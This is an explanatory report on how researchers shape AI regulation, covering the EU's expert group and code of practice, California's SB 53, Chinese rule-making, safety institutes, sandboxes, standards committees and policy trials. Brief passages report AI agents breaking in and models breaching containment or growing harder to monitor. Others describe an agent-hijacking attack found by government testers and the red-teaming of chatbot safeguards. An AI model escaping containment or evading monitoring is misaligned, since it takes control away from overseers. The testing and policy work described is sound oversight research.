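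Klöver and Fanta interviewed members for *No red lines* to find out why. Metzinger said the group's many industry representatives had pushed to remove the term. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC named the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group for large technology companies, who declined to comment. Twenty-three members came from companies and three from lobby groups, together making up half the group. Only four were specialists in ethics. Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" in slides for the European Parliament, and later accused companies of "ethics washing", or using a debate about ethics to delay legislation.

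This account comes from the people who lost the argument, but the final wording supports it. But industry does not explain every deletion. Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and the group reduced it to a footnote. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) writes that he worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out, and shares his disappointment. Researchers disagreed about which risks were realistic, so even a group with no company members would have had to choose which ones to include.

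Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of but also the best in the world on the subject, in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*. In June 2019, the group went further and called for a ban on AI-based risk scoring, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). After the Commission published a policy paper in February 2020, some of the group's members complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the paper mostly ignored their detailed proposals.

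Most of the red lines later appeared in some form in the EU's binding AI Act. The Act bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. It does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military uses. Metzinger's workshops may have helped keep these ideas under discussion, but campaigners and members of the European Parliament pressed for similar bans, so nobody can separate the workshops' influence from theirs.

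### The EU's code of practice

Researchers started work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models after the AI Act had come into force. Their job was to spell out how companies could meet the duties that Parliament and the Council had set in the Act.

The European Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Anka Reuel, who had co-written the 2024 paper on the gap between AI rules and technical knowledge. Anyone eligible could answer an open call to take part, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Companies that build the models also had separate workshops. The chairs drafted the code, but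 the Commission and the member states would decide whether the finished version was adequate.

One of the most disputed provisions concerned outside testing. In November 2024, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues wrote in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of the most capable models. The AI Office or an outside evaluator could do the tests. The drafters listed no exceptions, but they asked readers when such testing would be unnecessary and who would count as an appropriate evaluator.

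The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, narrowed the duty. A company would need an outside assessor for a given risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement.

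Under this draft, a company whose new model is better at biology than any model on sale in Europe would need an outside assessment of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the same model were no better at hacking than its predecessor, the company could test for hacking risks itself.

The chairs used the draft itself to explain the change. Some participants had wanted stricter outside testing, while others wanted it to be voluntary. Companies said there were too few evaluators and feared the measure would amount to approval before use. The chairs therefore specified when testing was needed and made clear that companies did not have to follow an assessor's recommendations. They also defined who counts as a qualified assessor, as every group of participants had asked.

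The third draft, in March 2025, dropped each commitment's performance indicators and narrowed outside evaluation again, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). Industry bodies still called the external assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The final version, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 10 July 2025, two months late. It kept outside evaluation as the rule except when a model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one or a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. A company that uses the second exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

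The companies therefore won exceptions but not the voluntary measure some of them wanted. The exception for similar models seems reasonable, since repeating tests on a slightly changed model takes up the time of scarce evaluators. The other exception could weaken the duty if companies have little reason to help increase the supply of evaluators.

Civil society groups had less success. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the chairs had moved risks to fundamental rights into an optional category. The chairs had replied in the draft that other laws and other parts of the AI Act dealt with these risks better. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, thought the third draft weakened safeguards "to no clear purpose". CAIDP, which belonged to three of the four working groups, complained that companies would have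 to tell the public little more than their contact details. The final code still requires companies to fully assess only four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, when they decide what else to assess.

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they comply.

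Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It started by asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, three campaign groups urge the EU to use its full powers and warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026). The first draft's rule on outside testing would have met part of this concern.

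### California after the veto

Researchers in California got a chance to help write rules because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in September 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

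Researchers had been divided over the bill. Bengio supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, publicly opposed it. Newsom chose Li to lead a new working group on frontier models, together with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group could recommend principles but not write a bill.

The Joint California Policy Working Group published a draft in March 2025 and collected comments through an online form with five questions (AI Alliance, *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*). It published the final version on 17 June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) summed up their approach as "trust but verify", meaning that governments should let companies innovate but get enough information to check what the companies say. Some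 sceptics of Newsom's veto liked the result, and the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called it a positive step forward.

Wiener had already introduced another bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it mainly protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 1047 had also included. In July, three weeks after the report, he added duties to publish safety information and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The timing is good evidence that the report shaped the added duties, but the whistleblower protections and the CalCompute plan predate it.

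| What the report recommended | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Publication of safety practices and test results | Large developers publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers publish a report with each new model |
| Reporting of incidents to the government | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Protection for whistleblowers, possibly including contractors | Protection for employees who work on the most serious safety risks, and an anonymous channel at large developers; contractors left out |
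| Thresholds that officials can update | Thresholds based on training compute and revenue, with a yearly review that can recommend changes |
| Assessment by outside experts | Large developers only have to say how far outside evaluators took part |
| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith | Nothing |
| Openness about how developers get training data | Nothing, though a separate law, AB 2013, requires a summary |

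The bill thus included most of the "trust" measures but fewer of the "verify" measures. A July 2025 version would have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote. California's law depends on what companies choose to write in their safety frameworks, although the state can fine a large developer that does not follow its own. Legal protection for outside researchers would have placed little burden on the companies, so its omission is harder to explain than the removal of the audits.

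SB 53 also did little to address Newsom's objection to regulating models by their size. The report recommended that lawmakers consider more than training compute, including a model's abilities and its effects on society. SB 53 added a revenue test but kept the 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold from the bill he had vetoed, so it still doesn't cover a small model used in a risky setting.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, and Reuel, another of its writers, were also vice-chairs for the European code. This overlap helped each team learn from the other, but it also makes similarities between the two texts weak evidence that independent experts agree. Berg's invitation list would have had the same problem.

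### How China drafts its rules

In China, officials write the rules, and researchers mostly influence them before drafting starts or by commenting on a draft. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has done much of the work in English on this process, describes a "policy funnel" in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). Ideas come from public events, party ideology, and debates among academics, think tanks, journalists and companies, and ministries then select and redraft them.

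The rules on deepfakes passed through most of this funnel. Face-swapping videos caught the public's attention, and regulators took some stopgap measures between 2017 and 2020. They also asked policy analysts and technical bodies close to the government to study possible rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Researchers at the technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfakes", and it became the official term. The regulation required providers to watermark AI-generated content and prohibited content that violated people's rights to their likeness or harmed the "nation's image" (Sheehan, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). Technical researchers could help with the watermarking requirement but had no say in whether the nation's image needed protecting.

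China's rules for chatbots are a clearer example of how a draft can change. In April 2023, the internet regulator published a draft that required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. No company could have guaranteed this for billions of documents. The final measures, in July, instead required companies to take effective steps to improve the data's quality. They also exempted systems that companies and universities develop but do not offer to the public, and dropped a requirement to retrain a model within three months of finding unlawful output.

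Chinese legal scholars had criticised the draft, and these changes met several of their objections. But companies had the same objections, and six other government bodies, some of them responsible for promoting industry and science, signed the final version along with the internet regulator. The published texts don't show whether the scholars, the companies or these bodies persuaded the regulator. The regulator also did not publish the comments it received, so outsiders know much less about who objected than they do in the EU.

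Technical experts have more control over standards. In 2024 a national committee, TC260, whose members include state institutes, universities and companies, set numerical tests for the chatbot rules. A company must have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at least 98 per cent must pass. It must also check at least 1,000 of the model's answers, of which 90 per cent must pass. Engineers can carry out these tests, but they could not test a promise that all the data are true. The committee could not change what counts as a bad answer, which includes political content that the state forbids.

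Scholars have been less successful with proposals for a general AI law. China still has none, although two groups of academics published complete drafts in 2023 and 2024. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, helped with the second draft. She also contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference. Its other contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, a state research institute, and foreign academics. Zeng Yi of Renmin University led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also chairs the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act. Researchers from China and Europe can evidently work together on the risks, although the report doesn't represent any government's views.

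### Timing and authority

| | Who chose the experts | When they joined | What they could decide | What changed in the text | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Berg, with the Academy's backing | Before any rule existed | The statement that NIH adopted as interim rules | Biological containment added | Watson, Cohen and a few others; scientists and politicians who wanted public participation |
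| EU expert group, 2018–19 | European Commission | Nearly three years before the proposed law | The wording of non-binding guidelines | Red lines and long-term risks removed | Metzinger, consumer and rights groups |
| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | The Commission's AI Office | After the law had passed | The wording of the code, within the limits of the Act | Outside testing narrowed; risks to fundamental rights made optional | Companies and civil society groups |
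| California, 2024–25 | Governor Newsom | After a veto, while a new bill was under way | Recommendations only | Publication and incident reporting added to SB 53; outside audits left out | Researchers and companies on both sides of SB 1047 |
| China, 2017–24 | Ministries and standards bodies | Before drafting, during comments, and when writing standards | Technical standards, but not the aims of the rules | Guarantee of accurate training data softened | Legal scholars and companies |

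Researchers who joined early had the widest choice of subject. Metzinger could propose a ban on research into autonomous weapons, which the chairs of the code could not have done because the AI Act does not cover military uses. But there was also more time for early advice to be dropped. The Commission's own staff wrote the proposed AI Act two years after the ethics guidelines, whereas the chairs wrote text for a document that companies signed within weeks.

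In every case, the researchers' text took effect only when someone with power adopted it. NIH could attach the Asilomar statement to its grants, and Wiener had a bill ready for the California report's ideas. The expert group had no such partner in 2019. A researcher deciding whether to join a drafting group might therefore first ask which official will use the result and by when, and then how many companies have seats.

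Publishing the drafters' reasons also helps. The second draft of the European code set out who had wanted stricter testing and who had wanted less, so outsiders could judge the compromise. To judge the expert group's work, they have to rely mostly on interviews with disappointed members.

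## How do regulators and researchers work together once a law is in force?

Legislators can pass a law that leaves technical questions open, but the officials who enforce it eventually have to answer them. They may need to judge whether a company's account of an accident is plausible, or whether its proposed fix would prevent another. For AI, governments now get regular help from advisory panels, state institutes that test models, supervised trials and standards committees. Most are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

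### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel in June 2026 to advise its AI Office on general-purpose models. The members serve in a personal capacity, and the Act requires them to be independent of AI providers and to declare their interests publicly.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's strictest duties. Suppose a company says it trained a model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the European threshold, but panel members notice that the model performs as well as others trained with three times as many. They cannot inspect the company's records, but they can set out their reasons in an alert. The Commission can then demand the records or evaluate the model, and may appoint panel members to help.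 The Commission does not have to act, but it would find it hard to defend ignoring a written warning from its own experts if the model later caused harm.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about the summer's break-ins by AI agents. By 14 October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

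Panel members contributed questions to these requests. The companies had to describe all instances in which models had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Without the word "all", a company might report only the escapes that had harmed someone. Uuk notes that in November the Commission asked for more detail, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers.

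Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Commission's powers extend. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Many of the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and a company may be testing one it has not released. But Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to deal with risks from development as well as from sale and use. The Commission therefore has a good argument for applying the Act if the company later sells the model in Europe, and a weaker one if it never does.

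The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Its members discussed their first priorities in evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They can propose their own topics, but the AI Office's priorities will probably take up much of their time. The Commission has faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), and a panel of part-time advisers can't make up for a shortage of permanent staff.

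The Act also sets up an Advisory Forum, whose members represent interests. They include companies, campaign groups and academics, and the Forum must balance commercial and non-commercial members. It can give opinions but cannot issue alerts. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that on 16 November members elected two co-chairs for two years. They are a manager at Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office. The Forum also adopted its rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice.

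Suppose the AI Office is considering a rule that companies must test agents on computers with no internet connection. The scientific panel could say whether such a test would miss dangerous behaviour that appears only online. The Forum could say what the rule would cost a small company and whether the public would accept the remaining risk. In the EU's expert group of 2018, the same 52 people handled both kinds of question, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the group deleted something because of the evidence or because of a member's interests. Separate bodies make such reasons easier to see, if the Commission publishes each body's advice.

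### How safety institutes test models

Britain and the United States test frontier models through state institutes that cannot demand access. A company agrees to provide a model, usually before release, and the institute tests it through a programming interface. Sometimes the company also supplies a version without the usual safeguards. If a model solves 30 of 50 hacking tasks without safeguards and 4 with them, testers learn that it has a dangerous ability and that the safeguards block most simple attempts to use it. They then try to get round the safeguards, as a determined criminal would.

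The UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, wrote a free program called Inspect to test AI models. A tester supplies a set of tasks and a way to mark the results. Inspect gives the model tools, such as a command line on an isolated computer, and records each step. It then marks the outcome, for instance by checking whether the model has found a hidden password. Other institutes can run the same tasks on another model and compare the results.

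*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. It reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect. It also notes that the institute attracts strong technical staff despite paying less than companies do.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that American government testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could combine these with a method of hijacking the agent to take control of the computer it was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Free help like this gives companies a good reason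 to cooperate, though they may become less willing if a test threatens to delay a profitable product.

The British institute's access to models has been uneven. In 2024, a House of Commons committee was concerned by reports that the institute could not test some models before release, even though companies had agreed to such tests at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, according to Computer Weekly. By July 2026, a minister had told Parliament that the institute received recent frontier models early from developers including Google DeepMind, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports.

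Two months later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain new models until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to make sure American systems were secure first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had not submitted one (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House dropped the request after 17 days, which *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work.

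A British law requiring access would not have fully solved this problem. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but a company might then sell its model elsewhere first, and the institute would no longer see new risks early. Still, Anthropic would have had a legal duty to weigh against the White House's request.

### The American centre

The American institute has had more trouble with its own government. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it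 has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed report on how to defeat a safeguard would help criminals. But the centre could publish its general methods and conclusions without that risk. Without them, outside researchers can't check the tests for mistakes, and the public can't tell whether political pressure has changed a result.

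National security agencies have also taken on more of the testing. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for assessing models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a classified test determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks for access to these for up to 30 days before the developer releases them to selected "trusted partners". The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

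The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and experienced staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. It also wants published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both changes seem worthwhile. They would keep the test questions secret, but a company deciding whether to cooperate could at least see that someone outside the agency had checked the test.

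### Ten gaps in British law

On 13 October 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from the AI Security Institute and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

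The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November as HC 689, praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will share a new model or disclose an incident. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act if the institute considers a model unsafe and the company disagrees. The committee found ten gaps in British law, most of which the EU has at least partly addressed for the most advanced models:

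| Gap in the United Kingdom | Closest EU rule |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Companies set their own risk levels under the code of practice |
| No legal power to obtain models | The Commission can demand access |
| No independent check of safety claims | The code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Providers must deal with risks from development, though lawyers dispute how far this goes |
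| No safety evidence required before release | Companies that sign the code send the AI Office a report on each new model |
| No mandatory incident reports | Providers must report serious incidents |
| No power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Weak safeguards for releases nobody can reverse | The strictest duties also apply to open-weight models |
| Inadequate liability and redress | The Product Liability Directive covers some types of harm |
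| Weak protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |

The EU looks somewhat better in this comparison than it should, because so far the Commission is known to have used only its power to ask questions. But if the answers are poor, the Commission can go further, while British officials would have to persuade the company or ask Parliament for a new law.

The committee recommended filling each gap and said that Britain may need several approaches together, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It did not settle the older dispute over whether the AI Security Institute should have power over companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*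 (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its position as a trusted technical body.

These views are compatible if Parliament gives the two jobs to different organisations. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can legally demand evidence from airlines, but the Civil Aviation Authority regulates them. Engineers may still speak more carefully to an investigator than to a friendly adviser. After September 2026, it seems reasonable to accept that loss of informality in exchange for knowing that the next model will arrive.

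### Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act also provides for cooperation before a product reaches the market. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a system under a plan agreed with a national authority, which advises and supervises it. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, but it is still liable for any harm to other people. At the end, the company receives a report that it can use as evidence in its conformity assessment, though the report does not certify the product.

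Every EU country must set up at least one sandbox or join a shared one. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Spain started its sandbox with a royal decree in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. In 2025 it chose twelve high-risk systems for its pilot, and that December its AI agency published sixteen guides that drew on the pilot. Official European standards were still missing when the guides came out. The guides are not binding, but companies outside the pilot can also use them.

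Companies and regulators in a sandbox may struggle to understand each other. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues found in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) that companies had difficulty turning legal duties into engineering tasks, while some national authorities had little or no technical expertise in assessing AI. Even a clear test result needs interpretation. An object detector that is 99 per cent accurate might be good enough for a security camera but would be unacceptable for detecting pedestrians in a self-driving car's path.

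The researchers, most of them at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, built a shared tool. A company describes its system, and a technical expert selects tests from a catalogue. The tool runs the tests, shows the company and the regulator the results on the same screen, and keeps a log that nobody can secretly alter. It then drafts a report, which the regulator evaluates.

The team revised the design after showing it to people at conferences and a workshop. Only technical users really understood the first version, so the researchers planned a simpler route for regulators. Participants who saw the second version said that many companies would need only a checklist, and that some could not tell which legal category their system belonged to. The third version added checklists and a draft classification form. About 70 people saw it, and the response was favourable. The feedback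 is useful evidence about what confuses people, but the team left a proper evaluation for later, so nobody yet knows whether the tool leads to better decisions.

A shared tool could also reduce differences between countries. According to Landa-Oregi and colleagues, the European Parliament has warned that companies might choose the least strict sandbox. Common tests would make this harder, although a lenient authority could still accept a result that a stricter one would reject.

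Financial regulators have used sandboxes for longer, so researchers can measure their effects. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. In a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering, compared with firms that did not enter, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The researchers thought the sandbox had reduced investors' uncertainty and the cost of dealing with regulation.

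Such figures are hard to interpret, mainly because the authority chooses which firms enter the sandbox. It accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied in the first two rounds, and presumably preferred the promising ones. Suppose 150 firms apply and the regulator admits the 50 that are well run. If 60 per cent of well-run firms and 20 per cent of the others would have found investors anyway, then 30 of the 50 firms inside the sandbox succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 outside. Firms in the sandbox are then three times as likely to succeed, even if it has no effect.

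Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by using differences in when firms entered. If two firms pass the selection but one enters a year earlier, a researcher can compare them during that year. But firms choose when to apply, and some may apply just before seeking investors. More importantly for AI, the study measured funding. It did not show whether customers were safer or whether officials wrote better rules afterwards, so an AI sandbox could help start-ups raise capital without teaching the regulator anything.

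When a regulator has more suitable applicants for a trial than it can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the number of faults in the products of those accepted and those turned away. It could also publish any guidance it changed because of a trial.

### The standards committees

A sandbox can show that a system finds 92 per cent of tumours, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, does much of this work for the AI Act's high-risk systems.

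The Commission first sends the standards bodies a formal request. Working groups of experts write a draft, and national standards organisations collect comments on it and vote. The committee revises the text, which in the normal procedure then goes to a second vote. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard get the presumption of conformity only after this reference is published.

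National organisations nominate the experts but generally do not pay them. A large company can let an engineer spend several days a month on drafts, while a university lecturer may get no credit for the same work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, looked at 143 members of the committee in January 2025 and found that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies. Groups representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses can take part with EU funding but cannot vote.

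Industry experts know what engineers can measure, so a committee without them would write worse standards. Paying academics and campaign groups for their time would be a fairly cheap way to balance the industry experts' influence, and would help more than just inviting them.

Several things made the standards late. The committee received its request more than a year before the Act was final, so it worked from a text that legislators kept changing. It also could not simply adopt existing international standards for managing AI, because these deal mainly with risks to the organisation that uses a system. A bank following such a standard might accept a program that wrongly refuses one good customer in a hundred, if correcting the mistakes would cost more than the lost business, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect the customer. The experts therefore had to write new requirements on bias, human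 oversight and other matters, and then find a wording that delegates from many countries could accept.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups finish six delayed drafts and to skip the second vote on any draft that passed the first. This saves months, but it gives the people with the most time to spare even more influence over the text. It would have been better to start with narrower standards for uses that already have good tests, such as reading medical scans, and leave the general ones until later.

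### Protecting outside researchers

Most researchers who find faults in AI systems work outside panels and state institutes. They test the public version of a product, and often have to break its terms of service to do so. A researcher who sends a chatbot 500 requests for help with a bomb, to see how often it complies, looks much like a criminal to the company.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing a model in good faith, provided they follow rules for reporting what they find. Suspensions are probably more common than lawsuits, and changing computer crime law would not help researchers whose accounts are suspended.

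In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue. The policy was also written with software flaws in mind, so it gives less assurance to someone testing whether a chatbot discriminates against women.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing. The evaluators must avoid misusing personal data, disrupting the service or creating serious risks to the public, and must give the company time to fix a fault. But the company chooses which applicants get this access. A researcher it rejects, perhaps because of her earlier criticism, would still have to use the public product under its terms of service. The AI Office could reduce this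 problem by hearing appeals from rejected applicants.

Governments can also bring in researchers temporarily. Under America's Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university can lend a professor to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable by two more, while remaining the professor's employer. The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs fellowships that place scientists in government, usually for a year. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior academics, including the Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield.

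These secondments let an agency bring in people it could not afford to hire permanently, and they help researchers understand what officials need. But a one-year placement is too short for a three-year investigation, and the expert leaves just as she has learned how the law works. Staff on loan from AI companies raise a harder problem because they may later return to a firm they have helped to inspect. An agency can keep them off cases involving their employer, but there are so few frontier developers that a case against one affects all its rivals.

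## Does involving researchers improve rules?

Panels, secondments and public consultations are based on the belief that researchers improve the rules they help to write. For that to be true, lawmakers who meet researchers have to use more research, the research has to change the rule, and the changed rule has to work better than the original would have. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a senator may quote a study in a bill she had already decided to write, or an agency may follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

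Social scientists have run randomised trials on the first step and, less often, on the second. The third is much harder to test, and there appears to be no trial of it for AI rules.

### Meeting congressional staff

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme on child and family policy, in the US Congress in 2019. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to the programme or to a control group that received only publicly available material based on research. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to a conventional training course.

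In the programme, a policy specialist first asked an office's staff what they planned to do and what they needed to know. The team then introduced the staff to researchers who worked on that subject and could respond quickly. The researchers wrote fact sheets, gave briefings and, if the office asked, reviewed or suggested wording for a bill.

About six months later, staff in the programme valued research as a way of understanding issues 7 per cent more highly than the control group did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued it for making specific decisions or defending a position. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the programme's offices than control offices introduced a child or family bill that referred to research, but they don't make clear whether this gap is relative or in percentage points. Across both groups, 65 per cent of offices introduced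 such a bill. If the groups were equal in size, a relative gap would mean roughly 72 per cent of the programme's offices and 58 per cent of control offices did so, while a gap in percentage points would mean roughly 77 and 54 per cent.

Contact with researchers evidently put more research into bills. It is less clear that it changed how lawmakers thought, because researchers could supply some of the wording, and a bill counted even if it only called for a new study. The trial also measured the bills that offices introduced, and most bills in Congress never become law. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) reports similar results for federal policy on substance abuse and human trafficking, and for state legislation.

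The one field experiment on AI policy concerned an even earlier stage, getting a lawmaker's attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff and a think tank emailed about 7,300 American state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some received facts about AI. Others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. A control group received only a description of the think tank.

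The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links and sign-ups for a webinar. The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. If 100 of every 1,000 legislators had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Researchers who want legislators' attention might therefore include a real case with their data. But a click does not show that a legislator understood the research, let alone used it in a bill.

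### Reminder letters in Brazil

Theories of lobbying assume that information affects which proposals legislators support, but *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) noted that there was little direct evidence for this. Some of the best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazilian mayors, who have considerable power to set local policy.

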